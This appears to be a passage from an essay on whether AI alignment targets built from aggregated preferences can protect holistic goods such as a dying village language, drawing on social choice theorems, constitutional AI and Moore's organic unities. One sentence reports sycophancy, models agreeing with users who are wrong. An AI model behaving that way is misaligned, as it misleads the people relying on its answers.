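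Newer methods try to preserve disagreement. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer beats all the others, and a single score has to break the cycle arbitrarily. One alternative that Halpern and colleagues survey has the model mix its answers in proportions that no other mixture would beat on average. Another trains separate reward models for different groups of raters. But each group is a set of individuals with similar preferences, so a reward model for the villagers would faithfully represent their willingness to give up the language.

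### Where an unmentioned good would have to enter

If no rater's choices depend on whether a language survives, the ratings provide no basis for scoring answers by their effect on its survival, and a better voting rule can't supply one. When two answers score equally, the formula for further training keeps their relative probabilities the same as before. The model would then treat the language about as well as its earlier training led it to, which is probably badly if few people have ever written in it.

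Conitzer and colleagues note that "dedicated others" might have to represent small children and non-human animals, whose preferences are hard to elicit. They don't have languages in mind, but a developer could appoint someone to represent a language too. However, a child or an animal has interests that a representative can get right or wrong, whereas the dispute here is over whether a language has any interests.

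The other opening is to treat principles as voters. Social choice theory doesn't require voters to be people, so several ethical principles could each supply a ranking of a model's answers, and a voting rule could combine the rankings. A principle that small languages should survive would be a holistic term, and its share of the vote would serve as $h$. In one design, raters justify their choices using a fixed list of principles, and the system learns to score answers on each principle and combine the scores. Whoever writes the list decides whether it includes the survival of languages. People could vote on the list first, but then the principle would be included only because enough of them wanted it, much like the bill of rights that Yudkowsky imagines.

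### Doubts about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premise that alignment means satisfying preferences, however fairly developers combine them. When a rater picks the less harmful of two answers, she is judging how well each meets a standard rather than saying which one she would like to receive. On this view, training on comparisons already aligns models with standards, and preferences are only evidence of what the standards require.

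They would therefore give each AI system standards that suit its role, negotiated among the people it affects and justified on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject. The standards need not follow the majority. With the copyrighted stories, for instance, the copyright holders could have a veto regardless of what most users enjoyed.

A standard of this kind could protect a language better than a preference score would. It might include a rule against assistants steering families away from small languages, which would apply even to users who didn't care. But only people are parties to the agreement and can reasonably reject its terms, so someone would have to insist on the rule. It is hard to see who in the village would do so, though linguists elsewhere might if the negotiation included them.

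Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with limited roles instead of one that plans for humanity. If a thousand assistants each help one household make a sensible choice, they may all meet their standards while the language disappears. Edelman and colleagues start from a similar worry, that aligning individual systems can't guarantee good outcomes for society, but they mainly blame conflicting incentives between companies, markets and other institutions, and the village has no such conflict. Somebody other than the assistants would have to look after the language. This isn't a decisive objection to having many systems, since a single planner could do much more damage.

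*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses professional ethics as its example of a collective standard. Nurses may emphasise holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, while both accept principles such as patient autonomy. Pooling everyone's preferences can hide these differences. Li also warns that asking communities to state their own values burdens them, and that the results may depend on whether they have the institutions to do it. A village with few speakers of its language and no language organisation would be at a disadvantage even if it wanted the language to survive.

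Preferences collected once are a snapshot, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, but the people who supplied them keep changing. *Constructive Alignment* adds that AI systems help shape what people want. An assistant that works well only in the majority language could make bilingual parents more willing to drop their other language, and the next round of ratings would record the result as their preference.

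### Thick models of value

The argument that preference models turn social meanings into private payoffs depends on a distinction between rules that regulate what people already do and rules that make an act what it is. For example, a convention makes clapping at the end of a concert an expression of appreciation. Likewise, if the villagers show respect by greeting elders in the old language, the greeting is itself the act of respect. A utility function can assign each speaker a reward for using the right words, but the reward doesn't explain what the words mean or why anyone uses them.

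Edelman and colleagues also argue that people don't always decide as separate individuals. They may ask what their role requires, or what would happen if everybody did the same. Parents who asked what would happen if every household dropped the language might keep it, as they might when CEV models them together. But in the village they might still drop it, because everyone would be slightly better off if every household did.

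Their alternative is a "thick" model of value, which restricts what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold, as a grammar restricts sentences. The model might admit only criteria that are part of living well, not those that are merely means to something else. It might require that a real community accept a norm. It might count a change in values as progress only if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one.

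The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method from Klingefjord and colleagues. In one case, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants may begin with a slogan or a verdict, and the interview moves on to what they would consider when choosing an answer, such as whether the girl can talk to mentors she trusts. They then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another. These judgements form a graph, from which an algorithm finds the values that the participants collectively regard as wisest.

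This still starts from individuals, but the procedure now combines the values they supply with their judgements about which values are wiser. A value can win because people consider it wiser than the alternatives, even if few of them held it at first, and that value can be collective. For example, a single participant who talked about loyalty to earlier speakers could add the language to the graph.

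However, if a value has to be part of living well, a wish for the language to survive for nobody's sake might not qualify. Starting from a community's practices would rely less on individual interviews, but a practice disappears when people stop following it. A model that distinguishes progress from drift could be used to assess whether the villagers gave up their language for good reasons, and in the example they probably did. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

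### Fixed standards and written constitutions

*Position* would replace aggregated preferences with a fixed minimum standard. Competence is the objective, while factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. Each has a test that doesn't depend on approval. For example, forecasting scores can measure accuracy, and clinical outcomes can measure the quality of medical advice. The paper's best evidence against relying on approval is sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to agree with users who are wrong.

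Its limits hold however large the benefit of breaking them, so a system may not tell a user a lie even if the lie would help the user greatly. A holistic good could be protected in the same way, by a rule that no gain in welfare may justify ending a language, but the paper proposes no such rule. It treats language, like register and local conventions, as a surface matter in which a system may adapt to its users. The rule of law is the nearest thing on its list to a good of a whole society, but the paper defends it as a precondition of large-scale cooperation and prosperity, a defence that a welfarist could accept unchanged. The floor also depends on human wishes more than it may seem to, because the paper justifies it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter.

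Written constitutions let developers add a good more directly. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model revises its answers to fit them, and another model then uses them to judge pairs of answers. Those judgements train a reward model, so the written principles replace many of the human comparisons, while much of the process stays the same. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution also combines principles, and that somebody has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

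Edelman and colleagues put constitutional AI in the same category as OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. They object that such texts don't specify how their values fit together. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems.

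A clause about culture, institutions or pluralism would be vague in the same way. If its purpose is to show equal respect to users from many cultures, it protects individuals. It is a holistic term only if it would still apply when no individual minded the loss. An instruction to "respect cultural diversity" could mean either. Even an explicit instruction to favour the survival of small languages would not set a value for $h$, which would be whatever weight the trained model came to give that instruction relative to the others. The developers might learn that weight only by testing the model on cases like the village.

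Such a clause would also govern the model's conduct, not the state of the world. An assistant could mention the value of the old language to every parent who asked, and the parents could still decide against it. The clause would also have no more authority than the people who wrote it, and a company that could add it on its own could also delete it. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI described their choice of principles as "fairly ad-hoc" and made for research purposes, in a passage quoted by Conitzer and colleagues.

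## Theorems that tie social evaluation to individual welfare

Economists have proved several theorems about rules that rank states of the world. These theorems show which properties a rule loses when it includes a holistic term, such as a clause that protects small languages. The mathematics is sound, so the arguments are about whether to accept the theorems' conditions.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

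Arrow's theorem about collective decisions concerns settled outcomes. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) observe, it is natural to read it as assuming that people are certain about the options and agree on how to describe them. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, instead considered how people rank *prospects*, which give each possible outcome some probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises of his aggregation theorem for a fixed population:

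- Each person's ranking of prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms.
- *Ex ante Pareto* holds. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous. They also require independence, which means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. We can represent any ranking that obeys the axioms with numerical utilities. Suppose a mother assigns a utility of 1 to her son getting a city job and 0 to him getting no job. If she is indifferent between him getting a village job for certain and having a 60% chance of the city job, with no job otherwise, the village job has a utility of 0.6.

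It follows from the three premises that the overall ranking orders prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

$$V(p) = \sum_i w_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$, and $u_i(x)$ is its utility for person $i$.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility $a$ for Ann, and a strawberry has utility $s$ for Bob. The overall score is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. We want to find the score $x$ of the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

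Suppose a fair coin decides which fruit Ann and Bob get. Under a "together" rule, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. Under an "apart" rule, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Under either rule, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so ex ante Pareto implies that the two rules are equally good.

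The "together" rule has an expected score of $x/2$. For the other, let $w$ be the score when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. An apple is as good for Ann as a chance $a$ of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut anyway, so Ann's apple alone scores $aw$. By the same reasoning Bob's strawberry alone scores $sv$, where $v$ is the score when he gets a banana and Ann a coconut. Since the two rules are equally good,

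$$\tfrac{1}{2}x = \tfrac{1}{2}(aw + sv), \quad\text{so}\quad x = aw + sv$$

The coin toss is the step that excludes the language. Suppose that Ann and Bob's places are taken by the last two households that speak it, and that the language survives only if both keep it. Suppose too that each household's welfare depends only on what it speaks at home. If one coin toss decides whether both households keep the language or both drop it, the language has an even chance of surviving. If the toss instead decides which household keeps it and which drops it, the language has no chance. Each household faces the same prospect either way, so ex ante Pareto counts the two arrangements as equally good. Anyone who thinks the language has value of its own will disagree. Someone who values equality might also disagree, since only the second arrangement leaves the households unequal. Greaves notes that people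 who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's principle gives no weight to what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values", and he later named it the individualism postulate. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that cultural values don't count, because Harsanyi knowingly assumed that they don't. It shows that if we leave them out and accept the axioms, only the weights are left to choose.

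The theorem barely restricts the weights. Doubling the numbers on Ann's scale and halving her weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so the weights mean little without a way to compare Ann's gains with Bob's. Harsanyi's original version required only that prospects equally good for everyone be equally good overall. He admitted in a note that this allows negative weights and that ruling them out takes another postulate.

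It is also uncertain what the sum adds up. Suppose a cautious villager thinks 25 units of well-being for certain are as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Her utility behaves like the square root of her well-being, since $\sqrt{25} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100}$, and adding up such utilities favours people who are badly off. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had therefore not defended utilitarianism, which adds up well-being itself. Greaves answers that "well-being" never had a precise enough numerical meaning for this to be a substantive dispute. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) take up Sen's related charge that the theorem hardly matters for ethics. Neither side's sum gives the language any weight of its own, because both sums include only individuals.

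In another note, Harsanyi allows something close to coherent extrapolated volition. Readers who distrust people's actual preferences may substitute the "true" preferences those people would have with perfect information and perfect logic. He also mentions using the preferences people *ought* to have by some ethical standard. Someone who believes the language should survive could then say that everyone ought to want it to, but Harsanyi warns that using such preferences would remove most of the postulates' individualistic meaning.

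### Why any holistic term breaks the Pareto principle

Harsanyi's theorem relies on probabilities and the axioms of expected utility. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell found an argument that requires neither. They circulated it in 1999 as a discussion paper, *Any Non-Individualistic Social Welfare Function Violates the Pareto Principle*, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 2001 under another title.

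They consider a function $F$ that gives every complete description of the world a score. They assume that there is some good, such as money, of which everyone would like more. They also assume that $F$ is continuous in that good, so that a small enough change in how much people have changes the score as little as we like. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose $F$ doesn't depend only on people's welfare. Then there are two states, $A$ and $B$, in which each person is equally well off, but $F(A) > F(B)$.
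2. Give everyone in $B$ slightly more of the good, and call the result $B'$. Everyone is better off in $B'$ than in $B$, and therefore better off than in $A$.
3. By continuity, if the extra amount is small enough, $F(B')$ is still lower than $F(A)$.
4. So $F$ ranks $A$ above $B'$, although everyone is better off in $B'$. This breaks the Pareto principle.

Suppose the village has three speakers left, and the target adds up their welfare and gives the living language a holistic term of 10.

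| State | Welfare of each speaker | Language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 50 | alive | 150 + 10 = 160 |
| $B$ | 50 | dead | 150 |
| $B'$ | 51 | dead | 153 |

The target prefers $A$ to $B'$, even though all three speakers are worse off in $A$. It would still prefer $A$ if $B'$ gave each speaker any equal gain of less than 3⅓. If the term were reduced to 0.3, the target would still prefer $A$ for equal gains of less than 0.1 each. The villagers' gains may outweigh a small $h$ in the choice they face, but with any $h$ above zero there is some possible choice in which the target prefers what is worse for everyone.

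The theorem doesn't show that the conflict is large or will ever arise. A term of 10 can never outweigh a total gain of more than 10, and a gain of 10 shared equally among eight billion people is about a billionth of a unit each. Kaplow and Shavell are right that someone who accepts the Pareto principle without exceptions has to give up the term. But someone who treats the principle as a very good rule of thumb might decide that keeping a language is worth the loss of a billionth of a unit per person.

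Kaplow and Shavell's own targets were principles of fairness, such as the idea that punishment should fit the crime. Their proof also covers the language because it doesn't depend on what the extra consideration is. Its most obvious weak point is the assumption of continuity, which Woo (2018) calls problematic in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*. Woo rebuilds the theorem on *proximity preservation*, a condition that prevents a social evaluation from magnifying small errors. According to Woo, this condition is much weaker than any version of continuity and has a substantive justification, whereas continuity is largely a technical convenience. If Woo is right, people who want to keep a holistic term can't dismiss the result just because Kaplow and Shavell assumed continuity.

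### One society or every society

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) published a comment on the article *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* under the same title. They accepted its result for a single society with one set of individual utility functions, but pointed out that social choice theorists usually mean something stronger by welfarism, namely that the same ranking of welfare levels must apply whatever utility functions people have.

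A rule could choose the state with the highest total welfare in villages that have a written literature, and the state in which the worst-off person is best off in villages that don't. Within each village only welfare matters, and the rule never prefers a state that is worse for everyone. But it isn't welfarist in the stronger sense, because the formula it applies depends on whether the village has a written literature.

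In their reply, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed with the point but called it irrelevant to their purpose. People who think that punishment should fit the crime prefer a regime where it does to one where it doesn't, even if welfare is identical in both. They want fairness to count within a single society. Similarly, the language's defenders want the state in which this village still speaks it to rank above an equally happy state in which the village doesn't. A formula that varies from village to village can't provide that ranking.

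The stronger kind of welfarism has its own theorem, often called the formal welfarism theorem. It applies to rules that turn any list of individual utility functions into a complete and transitive ranking of three or more states, and it has three conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule has to work however well or badly off each person is in each state.
- *Pareto indifference.* If everyone is equally well off in two states, the states are equally good.
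- *Independence.* The ranking of two states depends only on how well off people are in those two.

Suppose that in one society the welfare levels are $u$ in state $A$ and $v$ in state $B$, and the rule ranks $A$ above $B$. In a second society, the levels are $u$ in state $C$ and $v$ in state $D$. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to cover a third society in which $A$ and $C$ both have levels $u$, while $B$ and $D$ both have levels $v$. Independence implies that $A$ still ranks above $B$ there. Pareto indifference implies that $A$ ties with $C$ and $B$ ties with $D$, so $C$ ranks above $D$. Independence then implies that $C$ also ranks above $D$ in the second society. The ranking therefore depends only on the welfare levels, even if the language is alive in $A$ and dead in $C$.

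Pareto indifference, the principle that equally happy worlds are always equally good, is the condition that rules out holistic goods here. People who believe in such goods can easily reject it while still agreeing that a gain for everyone is always an improvement. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is more troubling for them because it starts from this more modest principle and uses continuity to derive Pareto indifference.

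### Letting the language break ties

One way to avoid that conclusion is to let the language count only when total welfare is exactly equal, so that the rule never prefers a state that is worse for everyone. States $A$ and $B$ both have a total of 150, so $A$ ranks higher because it has the language and $B$ does not. But $B'$ ranks above $A$ because $B'$ has a total of 153.

This gives up continuity, because the state jumps from below $A$ to above it if one speaker in $B$ gains a millionth of a unit. When welfare can vary continuously, no numerical score can represent such a ranking. For each possible total, there would have to be a gap between the score without the language and the score with it. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, and no two gaps could share one because gaps for different totals couldn't overlap. But there are more possible totals than fractions. If welfare came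 only in whole units, adding half a point for the language would represent the ranking.

The larger problem is that exact ties almost never occur. In the village everyone is slightly better off without the language, so the tie-breaker never applies. Letting the language also decide near-ties, where the totals are within five points of each other, would break the Pareto principle again, because that rule ranks states almost exactly as a holistic term of 5 does.

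### Counting attachment as utility

Another option is to keep the theorems unchanged and count people's feelings about the language as part of their own utility. If each of the three speakers would gain 4 units from knowing that the language is alive, the scores become $3 \times 54 = 162$ with it and $3 \times 51 = 153$ without it. Keeping the language then scores higher and leaves nobody worse off.

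Not everyone needs to share the attachment. If one old man would gain 12 units and the others nothing, the total with the language is again 162. The Pareto principle doesn't apply here, since losing the language would make him worse off. His neighbours might reasonably complain that they each lose a unit because of his feelings, but maximizing any sum of utilities can require some people to give something up for others.

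Welfarists often make room for fairness in the same way, by treating it as a taste people have. The legal scholar Robert Hockett (2008), in *Pareto versus Welfare*, thinks this misunderstands what a standard is. You may prefer not to endanger your neighbours by driving through their streets at 120 miles an hour, but the speed limit also applies to drivers who would prefer to speed. Similarly, a woman who believes that her village ought to keep its language doesn't usually mean that it ought to do so only as long as she cares. If the speakers' attachment fades from 4 units to half a unit, the scores become 151.5 with the language and 153 without it, so the target ranks the village without the language higher. It already does so in the original village, where the scores include whatever pleasure people took in the language.

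A follower of Raz would accept that result, and might add that a good nobody could ever care about has little value. But counting people's attachment to a good can't satisfy those who think its loss would be just as bad if everyone had stopped caring about it.

They could instead choose a theory of welfare on which a living language makes everyone's life go better, whether or not anyone notices. *Fairness Versus Welfare*, by the legal scholar Christopher Taggart (2016), shows how easy this move can be by imagining a theory on which each person's well-being depends only on how many potatoes there are in the Grand Canyon. Every new delivery of potatoes would then make everyone better off, and the Pareto principle would require us to approve. The principle therefore constrains a target only after someone has settled what welfare is. An objective-list theory that includes cultural variety is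 much more plausible than the potato theory, but its defenders need to explain how the variety benefits the villagers who have lost their language and are better off in every other way.

### Doubting unanimity

The remaining option is to reject the Pareto principle. Taggart argues that Kaplow and Shavell's theorem gives no independent reason to accept welfarism. This seems right about a committed believer in holistic goods. Someone who would keep the language even if that left everyone slightly worse off has already denied that an option is better whenever everyone gains from it, so they learn nothing new from the theorem. It is more useful to people who like both the Pareto principle and a clause about culture and have never noticed that the two conflict.

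Hockett (2007) goes further in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, arguing that nobody can recommend a policy while keeping strictly to the Pareto principle. To build a social welfare function, someone has to decide, on principle, whose preferences count and how to combine them. Most functions leave out animals, for instance, and Hockett suspects that this is at least partly a matter of principle. He then argues that anyone who acts on such a principle must think that doing so makes the world better, so a complete function would have to include the principle as a separate consideration.

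The last step is doubtful. An engineer needs reasons for making a bathroom scale show kilograms, but those reasons don't add to anybody's weight. Also, Hockett's principles are about how to treat people fairly. Even if these principles belong in the function, it doesn't follow that a language does.

Sen gave a more specific reason for doubt in 1970, in a result known as the impossibility of a Paretian liberal. In the village, for example, an evening class in the old language might have one free place. Ana thinks the language is holding everyone back and would like the place to stay empty, but she would rather take it herself than let Ben, who is impressionable, have it. Ben would enjoy taking the class, but he would enjoy seeing Ana have to take it even more.

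Ana would rather leave a place empty than attend, and Ben would rather attend than leave it empty. If people may decide their own evenings, Ben attending ranks above an empty place, which ranks above Ana attending. But both of them prefer Ana attending to Ben attending, which makes the ranking circular. A rule that respects each person's control over their own evening therefore can't also respect every unanimous preference.

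Ana's and Ben's preferences about each other cause the problem. If Barrett is right that only desires people have for their own sake affect their welfare, Ana's wish to protect Ben may not make the class any better for her, and the Pareto principle for welfare needn't apply. The parents in the village are deciding how to raise their own children, so their decision doesn't depend on meddling, and Sen's result gives nobody a reason to overrule them.

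People can also agree because they are making opposite mistakes, which economists call *spurious unanimity*. Suppose half of the households want their children to leave for the city and half want them to stay. All of them favour dropping the old language. The first group is 90% sure that fluency in the majority language will take the children away, and the second is 90% sure that it will bring employers to the village. Each household would gain 10 units if it turned out to be right and lose 15 if it turned out to be wrong, so each expects to gain

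$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 15 = 7.5$$

Yet whatever happens, half of the households lose 15 and the other half gain 10. An observer can see that the average is a loss of 2.5 without knowing which group is right. Greaves attributes the underlying argument to Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who held that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

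This is probably the strongest objection to ex ante Pareto, and so to Harsanyi's theorem when people disagree about probabilities. It matters in practice because parents who give up a language can't know how their children's lives will go. But Kaplow and Shavell's proof concerns how well off people actually are, and in the original village everyone ends up better off. The objection supports checking the villagers' forecasts before counting their agreement, but checking protects the language only if the forecasts are wrong.

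### The theorems and coherent extrapolated volition

Writers on CEV have used these theorems to argue about how an AI should combine volitions. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post on LessWrong, warned that Arrow's theorem might make any method of combining them unfair or inconsistent, even if people's preferences have strengths as well as an order. The most popular reply was that Harsanyi's theorem is more relevant. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes that case at greater length and recommends putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up, because an AI that did anything else could make a choice that was bad for everyone.

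That conclusion depends on every person, and the AI, obeying the axioms of expected utility. Yudkowsky's category of muddle exists because people often don't. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't provide the common scale, which can matter a great deal. Suppose three households are choosing between dropping the language, keeping it, and abandoning the village, and each household's best option counts as 1 and its worst as 0.

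| Household | Drop | Keep | Abandon the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0 |

Dropping the language wins. But if a flood-defence scheme means that nobody has to consider abandoning the village, the scales stretch to fit the two remaining options. Keeping the language now scores 1 for the second and third households and 0 for the first, so it wins by 2 to 1, even though no household has changed its mind about the language. Commenters on the 2013 post described this weakness in general terms. The designers could avoid it by fixing the scales in advance, but they would then have to say whose gains are large and whose are small.

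In the same discussion, Yudkowsky found it hard to see why anyone would object to a change that benefited everyone, as long as the gains were fairly divided. But he would refuse some deals that left him better off. In his example, a machine whose only goal is more paperclips gets a whole star's worth of them each time he gets one small being with a good life. He added that when a sensible-looking procedure violates one of these theorems, the axiom it breaks is often not very appealing morally.

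An AI can satisfy Harsanyi's premises and still protect the language if enough people would want this on reflection. But if it gave the language any extra weight, independent of what people would want, it would violate ex ante Pareto or another of the premises.

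## Wholes that are worth more than their parts

The theorems show what must be given up to include a holistic term, but they don't explain how a language could be worth more than what it does for its speakers. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known account of this kind of value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he argued that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". Philosophers now use the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from that sum.

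### Moore's examples

Moore's main example is a person looking at something beautiful. He thought being conscious of a beautiful object has great value. The object has little value if nobody is conscious of it, and most people would say it has none. Consciousness alone can't account for the rest of the value, because being conscious of something dull is worth very little. So most of the value must come from their combination.

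Moore distinguished a part from a means. If the laws of nature were different, the same good might exist without its present means, but it could never exist without its parts. For example, a school textbook is a means to a living language, which could survive without it, but conversations are part of the language itself. A part may still have no value by itself. Inferring that it must have value because the whole does is like concluding that each of two stones is two because together they are two.

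In the final chapter, *The Ideal*, Moore separated the value something has *as a whole*, which arises only from the combination, from its value *on the whole*, which also includes the values of the parts. His hardest case is punishment. Suppose a crime is worth −10, the criminal's pain is worth −4, and the combination of crime and punishment has a value of 11 as a whole. The value on the whole is then

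$$-10 - 4 + 11 = -3$$

For Moore, a crime and its punishment together are still bad, but less bad than the crime alone or the pain alone. He saw no reason to think that punishment ever makes the total good. But he thought that once a crime has happened, adding the pain of punishment might be worthwhile for its own sake, apart from any deterrent effect. An alignment target that counted only welfare would count the punishment only as more suffering.

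Compassion has a similar structure, because it requires awareness of someone's pain. But a reader of *King Lear* can feel compassion for imaginary pain, so Moore denied that a perfect world would need real suffering.

None of these examples shows that a language is a holistic good. In the case of beauty, the valuable whole includes somebody's experience, which a follower of Raz could count as part of that person's life going well. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) describes theories of welfare that already work like this. On these theories, what is good for a person is a whole that combines something like pleasure with something like knowledge, and neither is enough alone. A welfarist can therefore accept organic unities inside each villager's life. Believers in holistic goods must also claim that a whole made of many people, such as a community of speakers, has value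 that doesn't belong to any of their lives.

Moore tested for value by asking whether a universe containing only the thing being judged would be good. The example of the world with a single unseen Vermeer applies this test. The test is harder to apply to a living language, which can't exist without speakers. The nearest equivalent is to compare two universes of equally happy people, one with many languages and one with a single language. Many people may prefer the first, but this may be because they imagine its inhabitants having more interesting lives.

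### Where the extra value comes from

Suppose two things are worth 5 each on their own and 15 together. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, distinguishes two explanations. On the holistic reading, each part is still worth 5, and the whole has an additional value of 5 of its own. On the variability reading, the combination changes the value of the parts, so one of them might now be worth 10. Moore had to choose the holistic reading because he believed a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, not on its relations to other things.

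*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* attributes a version of the variability reading to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and argues that the two readings can always yield the same overall value. If that is right, the designer of a target could record the value of a language either as one separate entry or as extra value in each conversation its speakers have. The extra value in the conversations would be welfare only if it made somebody's life go better, even though recording it there looks more individualistic.

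Jonathan Dancy prefers the variability reading. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), he argues from a close link between values and reasons that even intrinsic value can change with context. *Two kinds of holism about values* presents the disagreement as a choice about which of two assumptions to reject. Additivism holds that the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole, and invariabilism holds that a part has the same value wherever it occurs. Accepting both would mean that fixed values always add up, which the paper treats as absurd. Moore rejects additivism, while Dancy rejects invariabilism. The paper favours Moore, arguing in part that Dancy's view multiplies values needlessly and that Moore's better preserves the link with reasons that Dancy himself relies on.

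*A Defense of Organic Unities* also sides with Moore, including against critics who call his position incoherent. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, casts doubt on the principle.

Shelly Kagan, who has defended a hybrid theory of welfare, raised a related problem about judging actions. James Rachels had compared two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and just watches. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objected that this argument assumes each factor adds a separate amount to how wrong an act is. In another pair of cases that also differ only in that one is a killing, the killing could seem far worse. If both pairs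 were good evidence, killing would be both worse and no worse in itself than letting someone die.

Kagan thought one could avoid the problem by rejecting addition or by letting one factor change the weight of another, much as Moore and Dancy reject different assumptions about value. His objection also applies to the village example, which isolates the loss of the language from the injustice and grief that usually come with it. A reader who decides that the loss didn't matter there can't conclude that the loss of a language never matters. A language might have value only when combined with something the village lacks, such as a literature or a community that wants to continue.

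### Two towns and a missing number

Suppose two towns can each follow tradition A or tradition B. Welfare is 10 in each town whichever traditions they follow, but variety between the towns is worth 6.

| | Second town follows A | Second town follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **First town follows A** | 20 | 26 |
| **First town follows B** | 26 | 20 |

We can try to produce these scores by giving each town its own number and adding the two numbers. Let the first town's number be $a_1$ under A and $b_1$ under B, and let the second town's be $a_2$ and $b_2$. Then

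$$(a_1+a_2)+(b_1+b_2) = 20+20 = 40$$

$$(a_1+b_2)+(b_1+a_2) = 26+26 = 52$$

Both lines add up the same four numbers, so they can't have different totals. No choice of numbers works.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Suppose we replace 20 with any number, $\text{low}$, and 26 with any larger number, $\text{high}$, so that differing towns still score higher. The two lines would then have to satisfy $2 \times \text{low} = 2 \times \text{high}$, which is impossible.

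The problem arises because the better tradition for one town is whichever of A and B the other town doesn't follow. This violates separability, the condition that how we rank outcomes for some people or parts doesn't depend on how things are for the others. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) define separability for populations as the condition that we can ignore any group that exists whichever option we choose when we compare the options.

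Every additive rule is separable, because anything that is the same in both options adds the same amount to each. The reverse is nearly true. According to Tarsney and Thomas, the main extra requirements are that the rule can compare any two populations and treats no benefit as infinitely more important than another. A separable rule can put the smallest gain for the worst-off person ahead of any gain for people who are better off, but then no sum of ordinary numbers can represent it.

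Kagan also asked why moral factors should add rather than multiply. If all the scores are positive, rescaling turns a multiplicative rule into an additive one. Suppose the first town's score is 2 or 3, the second's is 2 or 5, and we multiply them. The four possible results are 4, 6, 10 and 15. These can't be sums of one number per town, because then $4+15$ would equal $6+10$. But their logarithms are such sums, and a score of 3 for the first town gives a higher result than a score of 2, whatever the second town's score. Rescaling can't make a rule that values variety additive.

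Someone who believes that value is additive could still accept that variety has value. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its *features*. If the difference between the towns is a feature worth 6, the score of 26 is $10+10+6$, which is also how Moore's holistic reading would divide it. But that feature belongs to the pair rather than to either town, so counting it concedes the holist's point. A target that scores each town separately and adds the scores will miss the value of variety, however accurate those scores are.

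### Two different ways to depart from a sum of welfare

A rule can count only welfare and still not be additive. One such rule adds up the welfare of three villagers and subtracts a tenth of the sum of the gaps between each pair. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) discuss rules of this form in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, an earlier version of their paper. Suppose a choice gives two of the villagers either 10 each or 6 and 15, and doesn't affect the third.

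| Third villager's welfare | Others get 10 and 10 | Others get 6 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 − 0 = 30 | 31 − 1.8 = 29.2 |
| 20 | 40 − 2 = 38 | 41 − 2.8 = 38.2 |

The equal split is better if the third villager has 10, but the unequal split is better if the third villager has 20. In the second case there is already a good deal of inequality, so the unequal split adds less to it, and its higher total outweighs the addition. The rule therefore isn't separable. But it counts only welfare, so a living language still adds nothing to the score.

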